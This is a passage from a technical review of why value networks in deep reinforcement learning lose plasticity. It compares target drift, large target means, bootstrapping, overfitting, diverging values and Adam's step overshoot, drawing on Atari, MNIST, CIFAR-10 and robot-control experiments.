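The evidence is most direct for the claim that targets change. *Short-to-Long* (2026) measures target drift in Atari agents as the root-mean-square change between successive sets of targets for the same trajectories, divided by the standard deviation of the learner's first set. Dividing by this initial spread makes comparisons between discount factors fairer, because a smaller discount factor also makes the values smaller. Across 16 games, learners with smaller discount factors had less drift than learners with γ = 0.99. These measurements concern only the targets, not the plasticity of the networks that fit them.

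### Thirty random targets in turn

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a sequence of targets is harmful in itself. They replaced the digit labels of 1,000 MNIST images with numbers produced by a small, randomly initialised network, and trained a second network to predict these numbers. After a fixed number of steps, they drew a new random labelling and continued training from the existing weights. They did this for 30 labellings.

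The networks became worse at fitting later targets, and the smallest networks declined most. But networks with about a million weights fitted later targets better than early ones.

The images stayed the same throughout, and there were no rewards, policies or bootstrap targets. The same random process generated each set of labels, so later sets were no harder to fit on average. The rise in error must therefore come from the network's earlier training. But the number of updates rose with the number of target changes, so training for just as long on a single target might also have caused some of the rise.

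Lyle and colleagues also tried a sequence of targets that is closer to a value-improvement path. They labelled each image 1 if its digit was below a threshold and 0 otherwise, and raised the threshold by one with each new target. Labels could only change from 0 to 1, and only about one image in ten changed at each step. Smaller networks still had higher errors on later targets. This is weaker evidence than the results with random labels, because the first target is 0 for every image and so is trivial to fit.

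These experiments show that the decline can happen, but not how common it is. Lyle and colleagues chose the settings where they could observe it in the least time and with the least compute. They found it easiest to measure on tasks that a fresh network could fit well but that were not trivial. Lyle (2022) adds, in the doctoral thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, that the networks trained on each target until the loss converged. A value network's targets usually change before it converges, so it has less time to specialise in any one target, but it also goes through far more than 30 of them.

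The standard DQN network seems small compared with the networks that improved. It has only a few weights for each of the million transitions in a full replay buffer, while those networks had about 1,000 weights per image. This count overstates how hard the data are to fit, though, because consecutive frames look alike and often have similar values. Sokar and colleagues tested size more directly by making every layer of a DQN network two or four times as wide. The percentage of dormant units stayed about the same, and scores improved only slightly. Moderately larger networks therefore don't seem to solve the problem in Atari games.

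### Testing saved agents on new targets

To look for the same decline in reinforcement learning, Lyle and colleagues trained DQN, Rainbow and QR-DQN agents on five Atari games for 50 million frames. QR-DQN predicts a range of possible returns rather than only the average. They saved each network and its replay buffer every million frames, then trained each saved network to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised one on states from the buffer saved with it. They used ten random targets for each of five runs. After 50,000 steps of this training (the paper's appendix gives 10,000), networks saved later had modestly higher errors on average in most games.

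This is evidence of a decline in real agents, but it doesn't identify the cause. Between an early and a late checkpoint, the targets drifted, the visited states changed and the network received many more updates. The test may also have made late checkpoints look worse. Each checkpoint was trained on states from its own buffer, so late checkpoints may have had more varied inputs to fit. The random targets were also not centred on the agent's predictions, unlike those in the 2023 probe.

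In Bordne and Biedenkapp's SAC experiments, plasticity fell most at the very start of training in the two harder robot tasks with strong observation noise. Some agents received fresh networks every 200,000 steps but kept their replay buffers. A fresh critic has to rebuild its value estimates, so its targets drift again after every reset. When resets were the only intervention, plasticity fell less each time and eventually hardly at all, which suggests that target drift alone does not determine the loss of plasticity.

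By then the buffer held more varied data, and new transitions changed its overall mix more slowly. The pattern therefore suggests that the data matter as well as the drift, but the experiment was not designed to separate the two, and the policies that filled the buffer also differed.

### Fixed data, then fixed targets

Sokar and colleagues removed sources of change one at a time and counted dormant units, which never responded to any input. They began with supervised learning on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, training one network on the true labels for 100 epochs and another on labels that they shuffled every 20 epochs. The number of dormant units fell with fixed labels but rose with shuffled labels, jumping at each shuffle.

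They then trained DQN with offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts. The data was recorded play from the Atari games DemonAttack and Asterix. The number of dormant units still increased, but it decreased when they replaced the bootstrap targets with fixed random targets.

| Experiment | Training data | Targets | Dormant units |
|---|---|---|---|
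| CIFAR-10, true labels | Fixed | Fixed | Fall |
| CIFAR-10, shuffled labels | Fixed | Change every 20 epochs | Rise |
| Ordinary DQN | Change with the policy | Bootstrapped | Rise |
| Offline DQN | Fixed | Bootstrapped | Rise |
| Offline, random targets | Fixed | Fixed | Fall |

Unlike the experiment with 30 labellings, the CIFAR-10 comparison controls for the length of training, since both networks received about 4,000 updates on the same images. The difficulty of the labels might still explain the difference, because a network may have to memorise shuffled labels one by one. The offline experiment makes this explanation less likely, since the number of dormant units decreased there even though the targets were random.

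*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) repeats the shuffled-label test and also tracks classification performance. The standard network recovered poorly after each shuffle, while its effective rank collapsed and more units became dormant. This supports the supervised result and links dormant units to difficulty learning the new labels.

In both shuffled-label experiments, units in the hidden layers became dormant, and gradient descent changed those layers whether or not the new labels required it. This complicates the argument about the output layer that, according to Klein and colleagues, leads Elsayed and Mahmood to link changing targets more to catastrophic forgetting than to plasticity loss.

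### What the offline comparison leaves open

Sokar and colleagues conclude that changing targets are the primary source of dormant units and that changing inputs don't appear to be a major factor. The offline result shows that dormant units can increase without visitation shift. But none of the experiments combined changing inputs with fixed targets, so they don't rule out harm from visitation shift.

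Theoretical work by Wu and colleagues gives a reason to test that combination. They attribute plasticity loss partly to gradients that shrink in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of rounds of data collection. Shrinking gradients can slow learning without making any unit dormant, so counting dormant units could miss this effect.

Besides holding the data fixed, offline training prevents an agent from trying an action it overestimates and discovering the mistake, so its values can go wrong in ways that online experience would correct. Dormant units might therefore increase for partly different reasons online and offline. The greedy policy still changes offline because the maximum in the Q-learning target switches to whichever action currently has the highest estimated value, so the targets move because of policy improvement as well as bootstrapping.

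Fixed random targets, for their part, remove several things at once:

- Drift disappears, because each state and action keeps its target.
- The network's errors no longer feed back into its targets.
- The targets don't grow as the value estimates rise.
- The targets of successive states no longer have the relationship that the Bellman equation creates between them.

The drop in dormant units therefore fits the claim about changing targets, but also explanations based on feedback or target size. Two intermediate tests would help separate these explanations. One would use fixed targets from a trained agent's network, like those Bengio and colleagues used to study generalisation, which would have realistic sizes and patterns but no drift. The other would use a sequence of targets recorded during another agent's training, which would keep the drift and growth but remove the feedback.

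To test for overfitting, Fu and colleagues saved the Q-functions from one training run and then trained networks to follow them in order, using different amounts of data. More data reduced the error on states that the current policy visits, and sampling from a replay buffer reduced it most. The same design could test whether a network that follows a realistic sequence of targets loses plasticity even when its own errors can't affect those targets.

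Dormancy is also only an indicator of plasticity. When Sokar and colleagues permanently removed dormant units during training, DQN's performance did not change. This confirms that the units contributed nothing and seldom became active again, but it doesn't show that losing them is harmless, because the agents that kept the units got no use from them either. Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether dormant units cause plasticity loss or are only a symptom of it.

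Sokar and colleagues also found that higher replay ratios produce more dormant units. At every replay ratio, they refreshed the target network after 2,000 gradient updates, so an agent with eight times as many updates per environment step also had eight times as many target changes. Here too, the extra dormant units could come from either the additional updates or the additional target changes.

### Fast-moving targets and good returns

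Fu and colleagues found that slower targets helped only their two smallest networks (with 4 and 16 units per layer), which seems to contradict the causal claim. Their test isolated the moving target well, because it weighted every state and action equally throughout training. They also point out that a changing objective is not harmful in itself, since ordinary gradient descent amounts to minimising a new approximation of the loss at every step.

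Slowing the targets doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of change, because the network still has to get from its initial predictions to the final values, only in smaller steps. The experiment therefore compares fast drift with slow drift and has no condition without drift. Also, a network that lost plasticity could still learn enough to earn good returns in a small environment.

As in the experiments on digits, small networks had the most trouble with changing targets, and sufficiently large ones had little or none. An environment small enough to solve exactly may be too easy to reveal the problem in larger networks.

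Fu and colleagues also measured visitation shift in two ways. One was the share of probability that moved between states and actions from one round to the next. The other was the resulting change in the loss:

E_new( (Q − TQ)² ) − E_old( (Q − TQ)² )

Here TQ is the set of Bellman targets for the current predictions Q, and the averages use the new and old distributions of states and actions. Suppose a tenth of the training weight moves from familiar states with a squared error of 0.01 to unfamiliar ones with a squared error of 1. The loss then rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.1, even though the network has not changed.

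One study compared several ways of weighting the training data, using networks with two layers of 256 units. Giving more weight to states with large errors caused the most shift in the training distribution but still led to good returns. Replay buffers caused much less shift than training on the current policy's data. The amount of shift correlated little with returns, and distributions that covered states and actions more evenly tended to do better.

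Fu and colleagues conclude that neither kind of non-stationarity causes significant stability problems "when isolated", and that sampling error and limited network capacity matter more. This is good evidence against treating every change in the data or targets as harmful. However, every state in this comparison was available from the start and only their weights changed, so the result is less informative about plasticity in agents that train for millions of updates on images, where new data also include states the network has never seen.

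### Whether the loss limits what agents learn

Lyle and colleagues compared feature rank with scores in Atari games where Rainbow falls short of superhuman play. Feature rank counts the directions in which a network's features vary by more than a fixed threshold. Agents with a low rank scored less than half the human average, while those with a high rank tended to do better. Causation could run either way, because an agent that finds more rewards also gets more training signal for distinguishing between states.

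One run on a modified version of Pong also leaves cause and effect unclear. The agent received no penalty when its opponent scored, and it won no points during its initial random play. Its features collapsed into very few directions. Several million frames later their rank rose sharply, and the agent solved the game soon afterwards. Recovering its features may have allowed the agent to learn, or a first reward may have started both the recovery and the learning.

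An intervention called InFeR gives better evidence. It adds a penalty that helps preserve the network's initial features, and it greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, without any added exploration strategy. The state of the network must therefore have partly limited the agents' scores.

The same game complicates the claim about changing targets. If an agent finds no rewards, the correct value is 0 everywhere, so its targets barely change once its initial predictions have faded. Yet such games produced the most severe feature collapse, especially in QR-DQN. Lyle and colleagues prove that the features shrink to zero in an idealised model with many outputs and no rewards. A network can therefore lose the ability to tell states apart by fitting an unchanging target for a long time. However, feature rank is not the same as plasticity. In games with frequent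 rewards, agents became worse at fitting random targets even though their feature rank did not consistently fall.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) test the effect of plasticity loss on performance more directly. Partway through training, they make the network more plastic without changing its current value estimates or its number of trainable weights. If the agent's score then improves more than it would have without the intervention, a lack of plasticity was probably limiting its performance.

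Nikishin and colleagues found such improvements in a subset of Atari games where scores had stopped rising. Klein and colleagues list eight games from that work, including Phoenix, Seaquest and Alien, as a benchmark for plasticity loss. These improvements are strong evidence that plasticity loss can limit an agent in a single, unchanging game. A lack of improvement in other games is harder to interpret, since a more plastic network won't help an agent that never finds the rewards it needs to learn from.

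The intervention also doesn't show why the network lost plasticity, because it restores the ability to learn regardless of whether the loss came from target drift, visitation shift, large targets or long training. *AltNet* (2025), a later study of resets, still describes the precise cause as unknown and uses performance as a proxy for plasticity.

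## Rival explanations: target size, bootstrapping and diverging values

Besides moving, the targets of a value network can settle far from zero, and they contain the network's own predictions, which sometimes grow without limit. Each of these properties could damage the network or make the agent fail, even if the movement itself were harmless.

### Large targets that stay fixed

In the 2023 experiments on small image environments, DQN agents lost plasticity even when they only had to classify images. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) re-examines what those agents were learning. The optimal values are 1 for the correct action and 0 for every other, plus a constant shared by all states and actions. Most of the drift in the targets comes from that constant rising. Lyle and colleagues argue that the agents lost plasticity because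 of the size the constant reached, and that its movement mattered little.

To test this, they removed the movement. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST images (the appendix describes 10,000 CIFAR-10 images) with the targets

y = sin( 10⁵ f(x; ω) ) + b

Each network first trained on the high-frequency function from the plasticity probe plus a fixed offset b of 0, 8, 16 or 32. This phase had no rewards or bootstrapping, and the targets did not change. Each network then trained on a new random function, with either the same offset or none.

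The larger the first offset, the higher the final loss on the new targets. This held even when the offset stayed the same, so the networks weren't slow merely because they had to unlearn their old output level. Measuring plasticity requires a new target, so the targets did change once, but the networks with an offset of 0 went through the same change and learned the new targets best.

In a further control, the researchers enlarged the targets but kept their mean at zero. This did not impair later learning, so the damage came from a large mean, not from large values in general.

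### How the offset takes over the features

A network can easily represent an offset of 100 by setting its final-layer bias (a weight added to the output regardless of the input) to 100. Lyle and colleagues found that the biases of the trained networks stayed small, and that the features instead acquired a large, nearly constant component in a single direction, which the final layer converted into the offset. For a sample of 128 images, the largest singular value of the feature matrix was around 1,000 with an offset of 0 and around 100 million with an offset of 100.

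A likely reason is that the bias is only one weight among many. Adam moves every weight by a similar amount per step, say 0.001, so one step on the bias changes the output by 0.001. If the final layer has 256 features with values near 1, moving all their weights in the same direction changes the output by about 0.256. The earlier layers can speed this up by making the features larger.

A simple example shows why such a direction slows later learning. Suppose the prediction is a weighted sum of two features. One equals m for every input, and the other is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error multiplies the error in the first weight by 1 − ηm² at each step, and the error in the second by 1 − η. If m = 1, a learning rate of 0.5 halves both errors in one step. If m = 100, the learning rate must be below 0.0002, or the error in the first weight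 will grow. At that rate, the error in the second weight, which distinguishes between inputs, takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

Adam would largely avoid the problem in this example, because it scales each weight's step separately. In a real network, the constant direction involves many weights that also affect other features, so separate scaling helps less.

The direction also persisted after networks moved on to targets with a mean of zero. It then contributed almost nothing to the output, but the largest singular value remained high. The empirical neural tangent kernel had a similar problem. After a few hundred steps on targets with a large mean, it was close to a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one matrix, so an update on one image shifted the predictions for all the others in much the same way.

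### Why a high discount factor produces offsets

In the image-naming environment, a correct action earns an immediate reward of 1, and future rewards add γ/(1 − γ) to the optimal value of every action, right or wrong. With ten actions, the average value and the spread around it are as follows.

| Discount factor | Average optimal value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.3 |
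| 0.99 | 99.1 | 0.3 |

With γ = 0.99, the average is 330 times the standard deviation, although choosing an action depends only on the differences between the actions' values. The level these values share is also the slowest part to learn by bootstrapping. Lyle and colleagues found more plasticity loss with higher discount factors, but a higher discount factor also gives the network's own predictions more weight in the targets. Only the experiment with fixed targets separates these effects.

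Target size explains this environment well, and it should matter in other tasks with frequent rewards and a discount factor near 1. It doesn't explain why networks lose plasticity on shuffled class labels, which have no growing mean. Lyle and colleagues showed this loss themselves when they trained networks on random CIFAR-10 labels and replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, keeping the total number of replacements the same. Replacing all the labels at once caused severe plasticity loss, while replacing 1% at a time caused almost none. They therefore treat large target means and abrupt changes as independent causes. Target size also can't explain the feature collapse in Montezuma's Revenge, where targets stay close to 0.

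### Falling rank under bootstrapping

Bootstrapping might do harm whatever the size of the targets. Kumar and colleagues looked for the cause of the low effective rank they had found in offline DQN (often 20 to 100 out of 512). A dataset four times as large didn't prevent the fall in rank, and more gradient updates made it worse. They then changed one part of the training at a time in Atari games and gridworlds (small mazes where they could compute exact values).

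| Training | Environment | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap targets for a fixed policy | Atari | Falls |
| Bootstrap targets, with a new network in each round | Gridworld | Falls |
| Monte Carlo targets | Atari | Rises, then levels off |
| Exact values of a changing policy | Gridworld | No significant fall |

Rank fell even under a fixed policy, so policy improvement is not a necessary cause. The new networks each started from a random initialisation and still ended with low-rank features, so inherited weights cannot be the cause there. The cause of the low rank must have reached these networks through their targets.

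Monte Carlo targets remove both bootstrapping and target drift, so that comparison can't separate their effects. The test with exact values can, because its targets changed as the policy changed but contained none of the network's predictions. In that test, the rank did not fall significantly. This is the most direct evidence that bootstrapping lowers the rank and target movement alone does not, though it comes from a gridworld.

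These experiments measured rank, not plasticity. By definition, a new network has lost no plasticity, so if its rank falls in every round, low rank and plasticity loss can't be the same thing. Low rank did make other values harder to represent in the gridworld, where a weighted sum of the features fit the optimal Q-function less well as the rank fell.

### The recursion behind the fall

Kumar and colleagues explain the fall using a model in which kernel regression replaces the network. Each round fits the targets under a penalty of strength c, which imitates stopping gradient descent before it has fitted everything. The derivation has four steps.

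1. The learner computes its targets from its current predictions: yₖ = R + γPQₖ. Here R lists the rewards, and P averages over the next states and actions under a fixed policy.
2. It fits the targets: Qₖ₊₁ = Ayₖ, where A = G(cI + G)⁻¹, G is a matrix of similarities between inputs and I is the identity matrix. If a pattern across inputs has strength g in G, the fit multiplies it by g/(c + g). Strong patterns survive almost intact, and weak ones shrink.
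3. Combining these steps gives Qₖ₊₁ = A(R + γPQₖ).
4. Starting from Q₀ = 0 and substituting repeatedly gives

Qₖ = A( I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ⁻¹ )R, with S = γPA

Each additional power of S applies the shrinkage A again. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if S is a normal matrix, the singular values of the sum in brackets become more unequal over an infinite sequence of rounds. If S is also positive semi-definite, this happens in every round, and the effective rank never rises.

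For example, suppose two patterns each receive a reward of 1 and P leaves both unchanged. With γ = 0.99, both have a true value of 100. Suppose also that each fit keeps 90% of the strong pattern and 50% of the weak one.

| | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Weak relative to strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 56% |
| Round 2 | 1.70 | 0.75 | 44% |
| Round 3 | 2.42 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Limit of bootstrapping | 8.26 | 0.99 | 12% |
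| One fit to the true values | 90 | 50 | 56% |

A single fit to the true values shrinks the weak pattern once, but bootstrapping shrinks it again in every round. Each set of targets includes the previous fit's output, so the shrinkage compounds until the pattern almost disappears.

However, some of the unequal amplification in the general formula would occur even without fitting errors. If every fit were perfect, A would be the identity matrix and the sum would converge to (I − γP)⁻¹, which turns rewards into their exact values. That matrix also amplifies some patterns much more than others, because rewards that persist over time add up while alternating ones cancel. A fall in rank therefore indicates damage only to the extent that it exceeds the fall in the rank of the true values.

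Kernel regression also has no learned features, so Kumar and colleagues add an analysis of deep linear networks. They assume that gradient descent favours features of low rank. When the predictions nearly solve the Bellman equation, the targets nearly equal the network's own outputs, so the network mostly retrains on those outputs and the rank of its features falls. The targets have almost stopped moving by then, so an explanation based on target drift would predict the least harm at this stage.

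### Bootstrapping without a collapse

Bootstrapping doesn't always lead to low rank. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) varied the settings of offline DQN on two Atari games. Switching from ReLU to tanh units raised the final effective rank by about 67, and dividing the learning rate by ten lowered it by about 54. All these agents used bootstrap targets, and Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping alone can't explain the collapse. However, one kind of collapse, late in training and often with a drop in score, occurred only with offline temporal-difference learning. They attribute it to large numbers of dead ReLU units. Bootstrapping may therefore be necessary for this late collapse but not sufficient.

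They also questioned whether low rank hurts performance. Rank and score rose together in a narrow set of experiments with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates. The relationship disappeared and almost reversed in a broader set. Across 256 configurations on the two games, rank and score were strongly correlated in ReLU networks but not in tanh ones. Rank often fell sharply within the first few updates, sometimes to a single digit, without hurting the agent's performance.

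Kumar and colleagues tried to raise the rank directly by penalizing unequal singular values. The penalty improved offline DQN on all 16 Atari games they tested, by a median of 74.5%. With frequent updates during online play, a version of the penalty improved Rainbow by a median of 20.6% but made DQN 11.5% worse. So low rank probably harms some agents, especially ReLU networks that train for a long time on fixed data, but it is not a general measure of what an agent can learn.

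### Overfitting to early experience

Some agents that make many updates on little data stop improving almost entirely. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to overfitting. They argue that an agent can fit its first experiences so closely that it fails to learn from later ones. The resulting poor policy then gathers poor data, which makes recovery harder.

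Their most extreme test, heavy priming, used SAC to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. The agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. By then the original 100 made up only about 0.01% of the replay buffer, so the lasting effect must have come mainly from the networks or from the policy they produced.

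A second experiment shows that the policy's data were good enough to learn from. Nikishin and colleagues trained a SAC agent with nine updates per environment step. The agent performed poorly, but when they gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised agent, the new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. This result is consistent with overfitting, but also with plasticity loss or badly wrong value estimates, since a new network has none of these problems.

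The same paper contains evidence against bootstrapping as the main cause. Periodically resetting part of the network improved the performance of SPR, an Atari agent, by up to 40% when its targets included 20 observed rewards, but not at all when they included three. Targets with more observed rewards depend less on the network's own predictions, so if bootstrapping were the main problem, resets should have helped less with 20 rewards than with three. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that the longer targets are noisier, which makes overfitting more likely.

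They also show a run in which the critic's values grew far too large and had not returned to normal even after hundreds of thousands of steps. They treat this as one of several failures that resets can repair.

### Values that run away

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* that diverging values are a major cause of the failure. They repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, in which a robot finger spins an object. SAC agents collected 1,000 random transitions and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them before normal training began.

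More priming delayed learning but didn't always prevent it. During priming, the predicted values of the stored states and actions climbed to extreme levels. The rewards lay between 0 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no discounted sum of rewards could exceed 100. Hussing and colleagues point out that an overfitted network should be accurate on data it has seen and make its errors elsewhere, but these predictions were wrong on the training data.

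In an actor-critic method, this can begin with actions the agent has never tried. SAC's bootstrap target uses the value of the action the current actor would choose in the next state. If the stored data don't include that action, nothing corrects an overestimate of its value, and the actor learns to prefer that action. When Hussing and colleagues made the actor stay close to the stored actions during priming, the values still diverged, but much less.

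The optimiser also contributed to divergence. In networks with a smoother activation function than ReLU, divergence almost vanished when gradient descent with momentum replaced Adam, but was even larger with RMSProp than with Adam. Adam and RMSProp both scale each step using a running average of squared gradients, which suggests that this scaling is part of the problem.

The best evidence against overfitting comes from a change to the critic. Hussing and colleagues divided its feature vector by its length before the final layer:

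Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) / ‖φ(s, a)‖

where φ is the feature vector and w the final-layer weights. The size of a prediction then can't exceed the length of w, so the earlier layers can no longer inflate it. After 100,000 priming updates, the values were at a plausible level, and the agent began learning as soon as normal training started. It had just as many chances to overfit the early data, so overfitting can't have been the main cause of failure on this task. But normalising the features also changes the gradients in every earlier layer, so the experiment changes more than the size of the values.

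Divergence also occurred in ordinary training with 32 updates per step. On a humanoid running task, it began at different times in different runs, sometimes long after the start, which is hard to explain by the influence of early data. The critic's loss rose along with its values, so the critic was not fitting even its own targets.

The normalised agents still benefited from resets at 32 updates per step. Resetting only the actor gave much of the improvement, and resetting the critic as well gave a little more. Hussing and colleagues accept that divergence is not the only problem.

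The data were fixed during priming, but the bootstrap targets were not, so divergence is itself an extreme form of target drift. This explanation attributes the harm to the network's errors feeding back into the targets and driving them to absurd values, whereas the main claim is that even a reasonable sequence of changing targets reduces the network's ability to learn.

Diverging values may also lead to the other problems. Very large values could create the same dominant feature direction as a large fixed offset. In three runs with 75,000 priming updates, Hussing and colleagues found that effective rank fell as the values diverged. Agents could recover from a moderate fall in rank, but had difficulty when it fell very low. Chen and colleagues' reward-triggered loop is probably too weak to cause such extreme values by itself, because in their idealised case values stop growing at r/(1 − γ).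 Chen and colleagues also found that at high replay ratios a few weights can grow much larger than the rest, which they associate with plasticity loss.

### Adding noise

Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity and value divergence in the same agents. They reasoned that random noise should average out if an agent weights all its samples equally, but that plasticity loss would give early samples too much influence. Methods that preserve plasticity should therefore help more as the noise increases. They trained SAC agents for a million steps on three simulated robot tasks, with noise in either the observations or the actions and one, four or eight updates per step.

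As predicted, the advantage of periodic resets grew with observation noise. With action noise, resets still helped, but their advantage did not grow, contrary to the prediction.

Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that value instability was the dominant failure in their most difficult settings, while plasticity loss and overfitting tended to cause gradual declines. Their evidence that value instability dominated comes mostly from the four-legged running task, where standard SAC never recovered after its values diverged. On humanoid walking, agents lost plasticity without their values diverging in this way.

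Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, gives further evidence that value divergence and plasticity loss are separate problems. It was effective at preventing divergence, but plasticity still declined. So divergence can explain some of the most dramatic failures, but plasticity loss can occur without it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Training networks on another agent's recorded targets would remove feedback and could also separate these explanations. Researchers could record the states, targets and policies of a stable Q-learning run in an environment small enough to compute exact values. They would then train new networks on the same states for the same number of updates, changing only the targets, and measure plasticity with a probe. The table shows whether each explanation alone predicts a loss of plasticity.

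| Targets | Movement | Large mean | Bootstrapping | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded targets in their original order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, with the mean subtracted at each stage | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The final recorded targets throughout | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact values of the recorded policies, in order | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The predictions in the bootstrapping column are based on the assumption that low-rank features make new targets harder to learn. They include a loss of plasticity even with fixed recorded targets, because Kumar and colleagues' results with new networks suggest that the targets themselves cause the damage.

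Testing whether diverging values cause the loss of plasticity requires networks that compute their own targets. One group would train normally, and another would have its targets clipped to the range the rewards allow. If only the unclipped networks lost plasticity, diverging values would be the cause.

None of these tests covers the shrinking gradients in Wu and colleagues' theory. At the last step of an episode there is no next state to bootstrap from, so changing targets contribute nothing to the gradient. The part of the gradient that comes from new data still shrinks as the buffer grows. Testing this would require fixed targets and a replay buffer that fills gradually.

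## How changing targets make a network harder to train

When the targets change, predictions that matched the old targets no longer match the new ones. The resulting errors increase the gradients, which the optimiser uses to update the weights. The lasting harm depends on how large these updates are, whether they push hidden units in the same direction for all inputs, and whether later training can reverse them.

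### Adam after a sudden jump

Each update changes Adam's two running averages as follows, where g is a weight's latest gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

With the usual decay rates, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand or so. The steps are proportional to m/√v, so if the gradients suddenly grow, m adjusts long before v does, and the steps are too large until v adjusts too.

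Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, work out the size of the overshoot in a simple case. A weight's gradient stays constant for a long time and then grows by a factor k. Ignoring ε, the step after n further updates, as a multiple of the learning rate, is

( β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ) ) / √( β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ) )

Suppose the gradient jumps from 0.01 to 1, so that k = 100.

| Updates since the jump | m | √v | Step ÷ learning rate |
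|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

The steps peak at the twelfth update. Over the first 100 updates, the weight moves about 4.7 times as far as it would at the normal step size. A drop in the gradient shrinks the steps, and this effect lasts longer. If a gradient that has long been 1 falls to 0.01, the step is still only 12% of the learning rate after 5,000 updates.

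Lyle and colleagues (2023) showed how destructive the overshoot can be. They trained a small fully connected network to memorise random labels for MNIST digits, then repeatedly drew new labels. Once a network has memorised its labels, its gradients are tiny, so new labels make the gradients jump enormously. With default settings, Adam soon diverged. Most of the ReLU units died, and the network could no longer learn a task that a newly initialised network learns perfectly. A larger ε and a faster decay for v prevented the collapse.

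The jumps in real agents may be much smaller. Ellis and colleagues recorded the gradients of PPO agents in Craftax-Classic, a survival game where each new batch of play changes both the data and the targets. The overall size of the gradient rose by about 29% after each change, then fell below its starting level. For k = 1.29, the formula gives a peak step of only 1.27 times the learning rate. An average over the whole network can hide much larger jumps in individual weights, but these measurements show no evidence of the hundredfold jump in the table.

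The remedy that Ellis and colleagues propose is less informative about the cause than its results suggest. Adam normally applies a correction for the fact that m and v start at 0, which fades as an update counter rises. Their method, Adam-Rel, sets this counter back to 0 whenever the targets change but keeps m and v. The correction then multiplies the step by

√(1 − β₂ⁿ) / (1 − β₁ⁿ)

which is 0.32 at the first update and 0.15 at the twelfth. After a hundredfold jump, this almost exactly cancels the overshoot. Without a jump, it simply makes the steps much smaller for a while.

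On ten Atari games, DQN reached 65.7% of human performance with Adam-Rel and 28.8% with Adam. Clearing m and v as well gave DQN only 23.5%, so old gradient information seems to have been more useful than harmful in these games. The measured jumps in PPO were small, so much of Adam-Rel's benefit in PPO may come from a temporarily lower learning rate, as Ellis and colleagues acknowledge.

Setting β₁ equal to β₂ would also rule out the overshoot, because the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares. Ellis and colleagues tried this with PPO and found no improvement over ordinary Adam. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) cites other reinforcement-learning studies in which bringing the two rates closer together reduced instability, but doesn't treat equal rates as the best choice in general. *Adapt or Forget* (2026), a theoretical analysis of optimisers that follow a moving minimum,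 finds that lowering β₂ makes old errors in v fade faster but leaves a larger permanent error from noise. Raising ε to 0.1 in the example above lowers the peak from 6.6 to 3.6, but also cuts the steps before the jump to 9% of the learning rate.

An outdated v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, can cause problems even when the task doesn't change. *Adafactor* (2018) reports that machine-translation models trained with β₂ = 0.999 became unstable and took larger steps than intended unless the learning rate was raised gradually at the start of training. *Adafactor* also notes that the instability might have caused the large steps, rather than the reverse. Similarly, if an agent's values are already diverging, the divergence could be causing the large steps.

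### Dead units and linear units

Large steps do the most damage when they push a unit's weighted sum in the same direction for every input. Lyle and colleagues (2024) found that this happens just after the labels change. They trained a small network on random MNIST labels until it converged, shuffled the labels, and continued from the same weights and optimiser state. The network first erased its old predictions, becoming less confident in its outputs, and then learned the new labels. The number of dead units rose sharply during the erasing phase and partly recovered afterwards.

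Learning to tell inputs apart pulls a unit up for some inputs and down for others. Erasing mainly requires the network to shrink outputs that are too confident, so the updates to many first-layer units raised or lowered their weighted sums for all the training images at once. Here is what that does to a ReLU unit with three inputs:

| Shift | Weighted sums | Outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0.5, 2 | 0, 0.5, 2 | Nonlinear |
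| Down by 2.5 | −3.5, −2, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | Dead |
| Up by 2.5 | 1.5, 3, 4.5 | 1.5, 3, 4.5 | Linear |

A dead unit usually stays dead unless earlier layers or new data change its inputs. A linear unit, which Lyle and colleagues call a zombie unit, still passes gradients on. But a stack of linear layers can only compute what a single linear layer could, so a network with many linear units can represent fewer functions.

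Other activation functions have the same weakness. A tanh unit whose weighted sum stays between −0.1 and 0.1 outputs almost exactly that sum, so it is effectively linear. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several activation functions, the number of linear units also jumped right after the labels changed.

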